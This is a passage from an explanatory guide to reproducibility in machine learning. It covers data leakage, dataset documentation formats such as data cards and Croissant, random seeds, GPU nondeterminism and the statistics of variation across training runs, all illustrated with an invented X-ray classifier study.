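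The classifier may then succeed by recognising an old scar or a pacemaker, so its 85.9% is a poor guide to its performance on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real case from histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. A study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but it put observations of the same patients in both the training and test sets. The overlap in the X-ray study helps both classifiers, but probably not equally. If B memorises individual patients more easily than A, its lead of 1.8 points could come from the overlap alone. A card that gave only the number of images would not have revealed the overlap. To correct the fault, the team has to put all of each patient's images in the same set, then train and test both classifiers again.

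Other entries also raise concerns. The team used the test images to calculate the average brightness, and Kapoor and Narayanan count any preprocessing of training and test data together as leakage. The effect is probably tiny, because 500 images barely change an average taken over 5,000. The "Not checked" entry for duplicates is more worrying, because an image filed under two patient numbers could appear in both the training and test sets even after the team splits the data by patient. Pneumonia is also more common on portable images (50%) than on fixed ones (37.5%), so a classifier could use signs of the machine type to predict the disease. Only one radiologist read each image, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed with the labels.

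A data card gives readers the facts, but they have to spot any faults themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a stricter document, the model info sheet, in which researchers answer 21 questions and must argue that their study is free of each type of leakage.

### Croissant, a description for software

Prose is awkward for a program that has to find, load or compare thousands of datasets. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, therefore presented a common format for dataset descriptions, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. A Croissant file sits beside the data and leaves them unchanged. It has four layers:

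- general information, such as name, version and licence
- the files, with their locations and formats
- the structure, meaning how the contents of the files combine into records
- the role of each part in machine learning, such as which field holds the label and which records belong to the test set

For the X-ray study, the file could state that the images are in one archive and the patient numbers in a spreadsheet, and that the image number connects them. A program could then load the whole dataset with a few lines of code.

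MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) also strongly recommends a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every file in a versioned dataset. If the hospital replaced a single image in the archive, the checksum would no longer match, and a team trying to reproduce the result would know it had different data. If the Croissant file declares the split and a patient code for every image, a short program can also list the patients who appear in more than one set, but the format requires neither entry.

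*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) added fields to Croissant for subjects that datasheets and data cards cover in prose, including labelling, limitations, biases and sensitive information. Version 1.1 of Croissant, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can also link each file or record to its sources, the steps that produced it, and the people or programs responsible. Creators can tag a dataset with standard terms of consent, such as "General Research Use", and software can check a planned use against the tag.

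Software can enforce only what a dataset's creators entered, although MLCommons describes the format as an "active enforcer of data governance". Software cannot verify whether anyone asked patients for consent or whether they understood what they agreed to. Similarly, a program can confirm that the bias field contains text, but it will accept "none known" whether the team spent a month looking for bias or never looked.

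People also find these fields hard to fill in for someone else's data. Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers from Croissant's development community to describe ten popular datasets, with three people for each. The overlap in wording between their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.55 for the general fields and 0.41 for the responsible-AI fields. Free text varies more than a licence name, so the scores exaggerate the disagreement. But the volunteers also reported that facts about labellers or sensitive information were missing or hard to find in the datasets' documentation.

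### What NeurIPS required in 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for papers on datasets and evaluation. Authors who submitted a new dataset to the track in 2026 had to host it on a site where it would remain available and let reviewers open it without a personal request. They also had to provide a Croissant metadata file and, for datasets larger than 4 gigabytes, a small sample.

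The responsible-AI fields became compulsory that year. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, explain that standard information on a dataset's origin and limits should reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. According to the hosting guidelines of NeurIPS, authors must cover:

- limitations, including uses they advise against
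- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses, with evidence that the data measure what they are supposed to measure
- possible benefits and harms to society
- whether any data are synthetic, meaning machine-generated
- the datasets from which this one derives
- how, and by whom, the data were collected, processed and labelled

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a form for filling in these fields, tells authors that "may contain demographic bias" is too vague. They should instead state, for example, which countries most of the labellers came from and how educated they were.

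The NeurIPS validator checks that the file is readable, follows Croissant's rules and includes the required responsible-AI fields, and that the records load in a reasonable time. Before review, organisers rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file. Reviewers received an automated report on each dataset, but under NeurIPS guidelines they had to judge for themselves whether the authors had documented limits and biases adequately. They also had to report placeholder text, which could lead to rejection. If they were unsure whether the data collection respected privacy and consent, they could refer the paper to ethics reviewers.

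None of the required fields specifically covers how the authors divided the data, or whether images of one person appear in more than one set. The X-ray dataset could therefore have passed all four automated checks despite its worst fault, and a reviewer would have had to notice it. The dataset would have failed on access, though, because the invented hospital shares nothing with outsiders, whereas NeurIPS allows controlled access in rare cases, for ethical reasons among others.

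### How complete dataset cards are

Hugging Face displays dataset cards the same way it displays model cards. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. They found that 58.2% had a card file, but only 30.9% had a card with any text. Those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads, but just 82 datasets received 80% of all downloads, so the 95.0% mainly reflects the documentation of a few popular datasets.

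Among the cards with text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections of the site's suggested template, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues searched for the template's exact headings, so they may have missed information under other titles. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Card authors wrote far more about what the dataset contains and how its files are arranged. When they wrote about limitations, they often gave useful specifics, such as an unequal number of male and female speakers.

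Machine-readable dataset descriptions have since spread. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions in 2024, and MLCommons put the number at 700,000 in February 2026. These counts are a poor measure of how complete the descriptions are, because the main hosting sites generate the files automatically and fill in only the core fields, leaving the responsible-AI fields empty unless an author completes them.

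Some recent evidence suggests that the neglect of ethical questions begins in the research papers themselves. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft cards for models and datasets, and the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations. The researchers attribute this agreement mainly to a shortage of evidence in the papers, code and web pages, which left the language models with little to write about.

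### Cost, late documentation and scraped data

The most common objection to documentation is that it takes time. One team in the study by Pushkarna and colleagues spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of Wikipedia biographies, and rethinking the dataset along the way delayed the project further. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time and may reveal trade secrets or expose an organisation to legal risk, but they argue that it also saves creators from answering the same questions repeatedly. Twenty hours is modest for a dataset that thousands of people will use, but few people will spend that long on a small upload. A much shorter card could still do a lot of good, since two entries are enough to reveal the patient overlap in the X-ray study.

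Another objection is that people often write the documentation after the dataset is finished, when they no longer have the details. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the datasheet for experts documenting data they did not create. It omits all the questions on preprocessing and several on collection because these experts probably would not know the answers. Gebru and colleagues avoid the problem by having creators start before collection, but in practice creators often start later. Both teams in Pushkarna and colleagues' case studies wrote their cards after building the dataset, which made the work feel heavier. Vanschoren and colleagues' post on the new NeurIPS fields appeared two days before full papers were due, so some authors probably filled in the fields last, although the call for papers also mentions these fields.

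A data card written late still has some value if its author admits the gaps. Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' research considered known unknowns as important as known facts. The Wikipedia team also used its card to settle how the dataset should define gender, though it noted that the same discussion would have been useful when designing the dataset.

Data scraped from the web are harder to document, because even a careful dataset creator may not know who wrote a text or whether the writer would agree to its use. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting group-level information where it exists. For a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for example, facts are available about the workforce as a whole but not about each employee.

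Creators can also use only sources whose terms they know. *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, with a datasheet that lists the steps for extracting and filtering the text and removing repeated paragraphs and personal information. The team published its processing software but not the raw data, because the original collections remain public. Rebuilding the dataset from scratch therefore depends on those collections staying online and unchanged, a risk that Gebru and colleagues ask creators to address.

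The provenance fields in Croissant 1.1 can record which archive the text of an ordinary web page came from and what was done to it afterwards. MLCommons reports that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has adopted these fields. They cannot document consent if nobody asked for it before the archive copied the page, so the accurate entry is often "unknown". A researcher who needs proof of consent has to use another dataset.

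## What fixing a random seed controls

Even with a complete model card and data card, another team needs the random seed to repeat the program's random choices. A typical study needs several seeds, and setting them all does not guarantee the same result.

### From a seed to a sequence of choices

A pseudo-random generator stores a number called its state, and the seed sets the state's starting value. Each time the program draws a random number, the generator applies a fixed formula to the state, returns the result and stores a new state for the next draw. A toy generator might multiply the state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, while seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. Anyone who starts from 7 and uses the same formula gets the first sequence.

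Real generators have a much larger state and better formulas. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, tested whether the choice of generator matters by training a handwritten-digit classifier 30 times with each of seven generators. One deliberately bad generator lowered accuracy from about 97.5% to 94.4%, while the good ones gave almost identical results. The default generators in Python and its main machine-learning libraries are good enough for most work.

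The program uses the numbers in order, so two classifiers that share a seed can still see the images in different orders. Suppose the X-ray team gives classifiers A and B the same seed, and the program draws the initial weights before it shuffles the images. If B has more weights than A, the program uses more numbers to set them, and B's shuffling starts from a later point in the sequence. Adding one line of code that draws a random number can have the same effect.

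Using a separate random-number generator for each purpose lets researchers seed each one independently. Bouthillier and colleagues designed their programs to seed the order of examples, the augmentation and the data split separately. This was difficult in places because their version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, had only one seed for everything.

### What to seed in a Python study

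A typical Python study draws random numbers from several libraries, and seeding one does not affect the others. The X-ray team would need most of the following settings.

| Source of random numbers | What it might decide | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Python's own generator | Custom alterations to images | `random.seed(7)` |
| NumPy, the standard library for numerical work | Resampling, further alterations | `np.random.default_rng(7)`, passed to each function that needs it; in older code, `np.random.seed(7)` |
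| PyTorch | Initial weights, dropout | `torch.manual_seed(7)` |
| Data-loading workers | Flips and crops of each training image | A seeding function and a seeded generator, both given to the data loader |
| The split | Which patients land in the test set | `random_state=7` in scikit-learn, a library of general machine-learning methods |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings the program tries | The search library's own seed, if it has one |

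Separate processes called data-loading workers read and alter images while the graphics processor trains the model, and their seeds are easy to forget. PyTorch gives each worker its own seed, but according to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, workers might start with duplicate seeds for other libraries. If four workers then used NumPy to choose flips and crops, all four would generate the same sequence of random numbers, and the training images would vary less than intended. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) gives a short function that derives each worker's NumPy and Python seeds from its PyTorch seed.

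Scikit-learn splits data without a fixed seed unless the researcher sets one. Its *common pitfalls* page recommends a whole number in most cases, which produces the same split on every call, so models A and B are tested on the same images. If the researcher passes a generator object instead, every call produces a new split, and the two models shouldn't be compared split by split. For the model itself, scikit-learn recommends the generator object. Cross-validation trains the model repeatedly on different portions of the data, and the generator object gives each training run fresh random choices, so a good average is less likely to come from one lucky seed. The safest record of a split is the list of patient numbers in each set, because it doesn't depend on any generator.

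Ray, a library for training on many computers, has a function called *enable_reproducibility* that seeds PyTorch, Python, NumPy and the workers in one call. According to the documentation, the function can't guarantee identical results.

Old seeding code may also stop working without causing an error. *SPEC 7*, by van der Walt, Berg and colleagues, proposes that library functions stop using the global seed that `np.random.seed` sets. Several scientific Python projects, including NumPy and SciPy, have endorsed the plan, which provides for warnings during the transition. After that, a script that relies on `np.random.seed` will still run, but the affected functions will draw different numbers each time.

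### Why two runs with the same seed can differ

Computers round nearly every calculation with decimals, so the order of additions can change the answer. A standard 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
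- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small calculations that run at the same time. In some operations, each calculation adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing, which no seed controls. A different order can change the total because of rounding, though the differences are usually tiny. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum was zero, and the computer gave 102 different answers, all within a quadrillionth of zero.

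Such errors can grow during training because each update to the weights depends on their current values. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) fixed every random choice and trained the same network repeatedly. The trained networks agreed on every prediction when an ordinary processor was used, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on a significant number of predictions. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), programs that learn by trial and error trained for tens of thousands of steps before rounding differences led them to choose different actions.

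The resulting spread can be nearly as large as the spread from changing seeds. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), a study of image classifiers in Google's TensorFlow library, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones. These figures describe runs without the setting that TensorFlow has since added to make its operations deterministic.

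Another cause is automatic tuning. A graphics processor can often do the same calculation by several methods, and the software may time them and keep the fastest. The timings vary a little, so two runs can use different methods even on the same machine, according to PyTorch's documentation.

Parallel arithmetic can still give the same result every time. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. Many operations combine their partial sums in a fixed order, whichever part finishes first. The variation comes from particular operations, several of them in the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to correct the weights. PyTorch has four ways of computing attention, a central operation in language models, and three have a nondeterministic backward pass by default.

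### Deterministic modes and their cost

With `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, PyTorch replaces each nondeterministic operation with a deterministic version if it has one, and otherwise stops with an error. A separate setting turns off the automatic choice of the fastest method. Researchers can choose warnings instead of errors, but for attention PyTorch then warns and continues with the nondeterministic version. Runs reported as using "deterministic mode" may therefore not have been deterministic.

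The simplest check is to train twice and compare the weights. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) compared checksums of the trained models' weights and found that independent runs on the same hardware matched exactly.

Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning* cites 20–30% more training time for PyTorch's general deterministic mode, while *Mojo* (2026), a paper on software for financial AI, cites a two- to fivefold drop in speed. On those figures, a ten-hour training run would take from 12 to 50 hours. Both papers take their figures from other sources, and the actual slowdown depends on which operations a model uses, so a team should time its own program. It may not need the general mode. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning* instead rewrote the one operation that caused trouble in its baseline network,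 with a slowdown of about 1%.

Exact repetition lets a programmer change one line and know that any difference in the result comes from that line. It also lets an auditor check that a published model came from the stated code and data. For judging whether one method is better than another, running more seeds is probably a better use of computing time than exact repetition.

### Other machines and other versions

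Deterministic modes make results repeatable only on one type of machine with one set of software. PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results across releases, or between CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA guarantees identical results from cuBLAS, its matrix arithmetic library, only with the same software version, GPU architecture and number of processing units, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. Intel warns in *Numerical Reproducibility* that its math library can give slightly different answers from run to run on CPUs unless the user selects a special mode.

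A fixed seed can also produce different random numbers. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same sequence from the same seed only on the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. It doesn't guarantee that five requests for one number will give the same values as one request for five numbers.

Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, measured how much this can change a score. They ran three experiments five times each on every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments, for a total of 780 runs. In otherwise deterministic examples, accuracy varied over a range of more than 6% when only the environment changed. That is more than three times B's lead over A, but the range covers dozens of environments, and two similar machines would probably differ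 by less. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on two types of graphics processor can also give very different predictions for individual cases even when their accuracy is similar.

A paper should therefore give the number of processors and the numerical precision, as well as the software versions and the type of graphics processor. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) records most of this in an appendix. It also warns that the deterministic settings are "necessary but not sufficient" for exact repetition.

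*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, which argues that careful seeding and less parallel work within the program turn nondeterminism into a set of well-understood engineering problems. This is largely true for a team that uses one machine, but these measures help less when an outsider with different equipment wants to check the work.

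Results can be repeated across machines, but this takes specially written software. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a method NVIDIA now offers for adding numbers that gives identical totals on different models of its graphics processors. The method first groups the numbers by size. It takes 20–30% longer on large sums and so far covers only sums and similar operations.

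Making training repeatable on different hardware requires controlling much more than the seed, and few applied teams will go to this trouble. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did so in *OPEN-1B* for the whole training of a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They had to fix the order of additions in every sum and make each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, since ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips otherwise draw different numbers from the same seed. They also fixed the order of the training text, which normally changes with the number of processors. Nobody can rerun the full training on one computer, so they published all the data and a copy of the model from every 100th step so that volunteers could each check individual steps.

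### Studies that use a hosted language model

Many applied studies send questions to a language model on a company's servers instead of training their own model. The X-ray team might use one to read radiologists' reports and mark which patients had pneumonia. The team would probably set the temperature to zero and expect the same answer each time it submitted the same report.

He tested this with an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

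He showed that when a model is only answering questions, the operations involved normally add numbers in a fixed order, so the usual explanation, that parallel calculations finish in varying order, is mostly wrong. But that order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. One processing unit might do a whole sum for one request when the server is busy, but the software may split the same sum among several idle units to save time when it is quiet, which changes the rounding. Users can't control how many other people are using the service, so to them the result varies unpredictably.

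He then rewrote the operations so that they add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version, with an average slowdown of about 34%. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Users can also attach a seed to each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above zero. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese large language model DeepSeek-V4 was trained with software whose results are deterministic and don't depend on batch size.

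Researchers who run an open model on their own server can use these solutions. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to implement them. Even if the service accepts a seed, the seed fixes only the draws from the model's probabilities, which may still shift slightly with the batch size.

The provider can also change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the model's name. Donaghy and colleagues point out that users of a closed model can't inspect how it was made, and that companies can downgrade the version paying subscribers get. If the model changes halfway through the X-ray study, the first thousand reports and the second thousand may have labels from different systems. The team could check for this by sending the same 50 reports several times at the start, in the middle and at the end. A shift in the labels between these stages that is larger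 than the usual variation between repeats would suggest a change.

Since no seed can identify such a run, the paper should give the details that narrow down what happened:

- the provider, the exact version name of the model, and whether the team used the programming interface or the chat website
- the dates of the first and last requests
- the full prompts, including any standing instructions
- the temperature, the length limit and every other setting the team could choose
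- the number of times the team sent each request, and how it combined the answers
- all the raw answers, along with the code that turned them into scores

The raw answers matter most, because with them a reader can recalculate the score and look for errors even after the provider has withdrawn the model. If the conclusion depends heavily on one hosted model, the team can also repeat the study with an open model whose files will stay available.

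### Safe and risky uses of seeds

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined what researchers use seeds for. He searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". He collected the first 100 results, removed those that did not fit, and sorted the remaining 85, published between 2015 and 2021, into five groups by how they used seeds.

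| Use | What the researchers do | Bethard's view | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Train with several seeds and keep the model that does best on the validation set | Safe | 12 |
| Ensemble | Train several models with different seeds and let them vote | Safe | 13 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Report how much a model's score changes with the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Single fixed seed | Use one seed throughout, for consistency or repeatability | Risky | 24 |
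| Performance comparison | Vary only the seed and use the scores to decide which method is better | Risky | 24 |

Of the 85 articles, 48 (56%) used random seeds in a risky way, and the proportion did not clearly fall over the years. One person classified the articles, and the sample is small and excludes papers that never mention a seed. Bethard suspects that many of those papers used a single fixed seed, so the true share is probably higher.

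He gives two reasons against using a single fixed seed. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result, because results can differ between machines and software versions. It may also understate the method's performance, because the seed affects the score just as the learning rate does, and a team that tries only one seed has probably missed a better one.

Bethard's objection to comparing methods by varying only the seed is less obvious, since other researchers recommend exactly that. He says the right procedure depends on what is being compared. To compare the best model each method can produce, a team should choose the seed on the validation set like any other hyperparameter, then resample the test set to estimate the uncertainty. Scores from a range of seeds don't measure this, because most of those models are not the best ones. To compare the methods in general, a team should vary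 all the hyperparameters along with the seed, because the seed alone covers a small and unrepresentative part of what each method can do. This fits the finding of Bouthillier and colleagues that initial weights account for less variation than the choice of data. Still, "risky" seems too harsh a label for a comparison over ten seeds when the common alternative is to use one. Such a comparison is sound as long as the claim is only that B beats A with the settings and data split tested.

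The advice to tune the seed is also disputed, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends against it. Each position makes sense for a different purpose. A hospital that wants one good classifier can reasonably train ten and keep the one that does best on the validation set. But a good learning rate will often work well on similar data, and there is no reason to expect a good seed to do the same. A team comparing A and B that trains A once but picks the best of ten seeds for B gives B an unfair advantage, so it should report how many seeds it tried for each.

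If the X-ray team sets every seed to 7, turns on deterministic mode and trains B ten times on one machine, it will get 85.9% every time. The 2018 reinforcement-learning researchers likewise trained five deterministic programs and got learning curves that overlapped exactly. Such agreement is evidence only that the software is repeatable. Krishnamachari describes a single run as one sample from a distribution, and the team's ten runs just repeat the same sample. That sample could be far from typical, since David Picard's search over up to 10,000 seeds, which Antunes cites, found a few extreme outliers. Publishing the seed lets others repeat the team's run but doesn't help them judge how typical its result is.

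## Measuring the spread across runs

The X-ray team has to train both classifiers again with other seeds to find out how typical its first result was. Suppose it trains each one five times, using a different seed each time but the same data split and hyperparameters. The two runs it originally published are the ones with seed 7.

| Seed | A (%) | B (%) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 84.1 | 85.9 | +1.8 |
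| 8 | 85.0 | 84.2 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 83.2 | 86.1 | +2.9 |
| 10 | 85.6 | 83.8 | −1.8 |
| 11 | 84.6 | 85.5 | +0.9 |
| Mean | 84.5 | 85.1 | +0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.91 |

B's published lead of 1.8 points was lucky. Its average lead across the five seeds is 0.6 points, and A wins under two of them.

### Four formulas

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the scores of n runs, and Σ means adding up over all of them.

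| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, x̄ | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | What does the method score on average? | 85.1 |
| Sample standard deviation, s | √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)] | How far from the average does a single run typically land? | 1.04 |
| Standard error | s / √n | How precisely do these runs pin down the average? | 0.46 |
| 95% confidence interval | x̄ ± t × s / √n | Which averages are compatible with these runs? | 83.8 to 86.4 |

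B's five scores lie 0.8, −0.9, 1.0, −1.3 and 0.4 points from their mean. The squared distances add up to 4.30. Dividing by 4 gives the variance, 1.075, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.04. The formula divides by n − 1 because the scores always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, and dividing by n would make the spread look too small.

A hospital that plans to train B once needs the standard deviation, because its run will typically differ from the average by about a point. A researcher making a claim about B's average needs the standard error. With 20 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.23, while the standard deviation would stay near 1.04, since extra runs do not make training less variable.

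The multiplier t accounts for s being only an estimate. For a 95% interval it is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. An interval from two runs is therefore nearly useless. The method also assumes that scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which five runs are too few to check.

A paper could correctly print B's result as 85.1 ± 1.04 (standard deviation), 85.1 ± 0.46 (standard error) or 85.1 ± 1.29 (confidence interval), so readers can't interpret the number after the ± without a label. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, criticises AI companies for usually drawing one standard error on each side of a score, often with no label. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time (63% with five runs), yet readers tend to treat a gap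 between two bars as near-certain evidence of a real difference. Arawjo recommends 95% confidence intervals, always labelled.

### An interval for B's lead

Comparing two error bars by eye is a poor test even when both show 95% intervals, because they can overlap although the difference is statistically significant. Krishnamachari recommends calculating an interval for the difference itself. If the runs of A and B are independent, the variances of the two means add up:

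standard error of the difference = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B) = √(0.83/5 + 1.075/5) = 0.62

(An appendix to the paper by Bouthillier and colleagues adds the standard deviations instead. That is a slip, and their main text has the right formula.)

The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of information behind the estimated spread. Welch's method, which allows A and B to have different spreads, calculates them as

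(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)]

For the X-ray runs this gives 7.9, and t is then 2.31. The interval is 0.6 ± 1.43, or about −0.8 to 2.0 points. The runs are compatible with B being 2 points better and with A being almost a point better, so they don't support a claim that B outperforms A or that the two perform equally well.

### Why a shared seed need not match two runs

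It is tempting to treat A's and B's runs with seed 7 as a matched pair, the runs with seed 8 as another, and so on. The analysis then uses only the five differences in the right-hand column of the table. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores under the same seed, the variance of a difference is

s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B

Pairing therefore helps when r is positive, meaning that a seed that is good for A also tends to be good for B. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states this condition for simulations with learning agents and notes that pairing is no better than independent runs when there is no correlation.

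In the X-ray table, r is −0.92. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.91, and the paired interval runs from −1.8 to 3.0, much wider than the unpaired one. The negative correlation is probably due to chance, since there are only five pairs and A and B have different numbers of weights, so the same seed gives them unrelated random choices. The team should decide whether to pair before it sees the scores, because choosing the narrower interval afterwards would make the result look more certain than it is.

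Using the same seed for two training methods can have little effect on how similar their models' outputs are. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared image classifiers trained by two methods, each with seeds 42 and 123. The scores that models from different methods gave the same images had a correlation of 0.878 when the models shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not.

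Pairing can widen the confidence interval when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it whenever there is doubt because they expect it to do no harm. With five pairs, there are four degrees of freedom instead of eight, so the critical t value for a 95% interval rises from 2.31 to 2.78. If the paired results are uncorrelated, this makes the interval about 20% wider.

To get genuine pairs, researchers have to share the random choices themselves, not just the seed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) gives an example with simulated mothers, some of whom receive a treatment that prevents heavy bleeding after birth. When the simulations with and without treatment shared a seed but each drew all its numbers from one central generator, their birth counts soon diverged. Matching the individual random draws kept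 the counts much closer. Krishnamachari similarly advises people comparing computer schedulers to generate the jobs once per seed and replay them under each method. The X-ray team could draw five data splits, save the lists of patients, and train both A and B on every split. A hard set of test patients would then lower both scores, and much of that effect would cancel in the difference.

### Uncertainty from the test set

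The five runs all used the same 500 test images, so the error from that small sample remains in every score. For a classifier that is right with probability p on each of m independent images, the standard error of the accuracy is

√[p(1 − p) / m] = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

More seeds do not solve this problem. Training B 100 times would cut the standard error across runs to about 0.1, but all 100 models would be tested on the same images, and if these were unusually easy, nearly every score would be too high. Averaging over runs reduces only the part of the error that differs from model to model. The reliable remedy is to use more test images. Halving the error that comes from the choice of images takes four times as many, or 2,000.

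Either source of uncertainty can be larger. Knopov and Shvai analysed two public collections of models. One has 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed, and the other has 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT, which its developers then adapted to several tasks. The last column below is calculated from their figures using the formula above.

| Task | Test items | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Standard error from the test set (points) |
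|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 277 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) | 872 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 9,815 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On SST-2, all 25 models classified the same 82% of the sentences correctly, so their scores barely differed. Someone who looked only at the spread across runs would think the accuracy was known to within half a point, but a new set of 872 sentences could easily change it by a full point.

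Even when A and B are tested on the same images, the set may happen to suit B better than A. Knopov and Shvai show that more runs do not shrink this advantage and that the spread between runs does not reveal it. The interval from −0.8 to 2.0 therefore applies only to B's lead on these 500 images, and the uncertainty about its lead on new patients is larger.

Very small test sets can also mislead a team about which version of a model to keep. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to improving language models with automatically checked rewards, describes a search agent that answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly. The same version scored 55.6% on 500 questions. At an accuracy near one half, the 95% interval extends about 16 points on each side with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

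### Which sources of chance to vary

So far the team has changed the seed but kept one data split and one set of hyperparameters. Bouthillier and colleagues explain why more runs of this kind soon stop helping. If σ is the standard deviation of a single score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the mean of k runs is

σ²/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρσ²

Runs that share a split also share its good or bad luck, so they are correlated. As k grows, the σ²/k part of the variance of their mean shrinks, but the rest approaches ρσ². If σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.5, five runs give a standard error of 1.55 points, and 100 runs still give 1.42. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error falls from 1.06 points with five runs to 0.66 with 100.

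Varying more sources of chance can make the average score more trustworthy, even as it makes single scores more scattered. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this on five tasks against an ideal procedure, in which every run has its own data split, seeds and hyperparameter search. When 100 runs differed only in their initial weights, their average was at best as precise as the average of two ideal runs. New data splits raised this to the equivalent of between two and ten ideal runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search gave the equivalent of between two and 100.

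The ideal procedure took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, while a single hyperparameter search followed by 100 runs took 21 hours. The practical advice is therefore to search once and then vary everything else. However, the range from two to 100 is wide, and at the low end one unlucky search still removes most of the benefit of repeating runs.

For the X-ray team, this means drawing a new split by patient for every run and using new seeds for the initial weights, image order, augmentation and dropout. A and B should share the splits, and each should get its own hyperparameter search with the same number of trials.

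### Repeated cross-validation

Drawing new splits also reduces the error from a small test set. If each split puts a random 10% of the patients in the test set, about 88% of them will have been in a test set at least once after 20 splits. This is a form of cross-validation, and its result is the average score over all splits.

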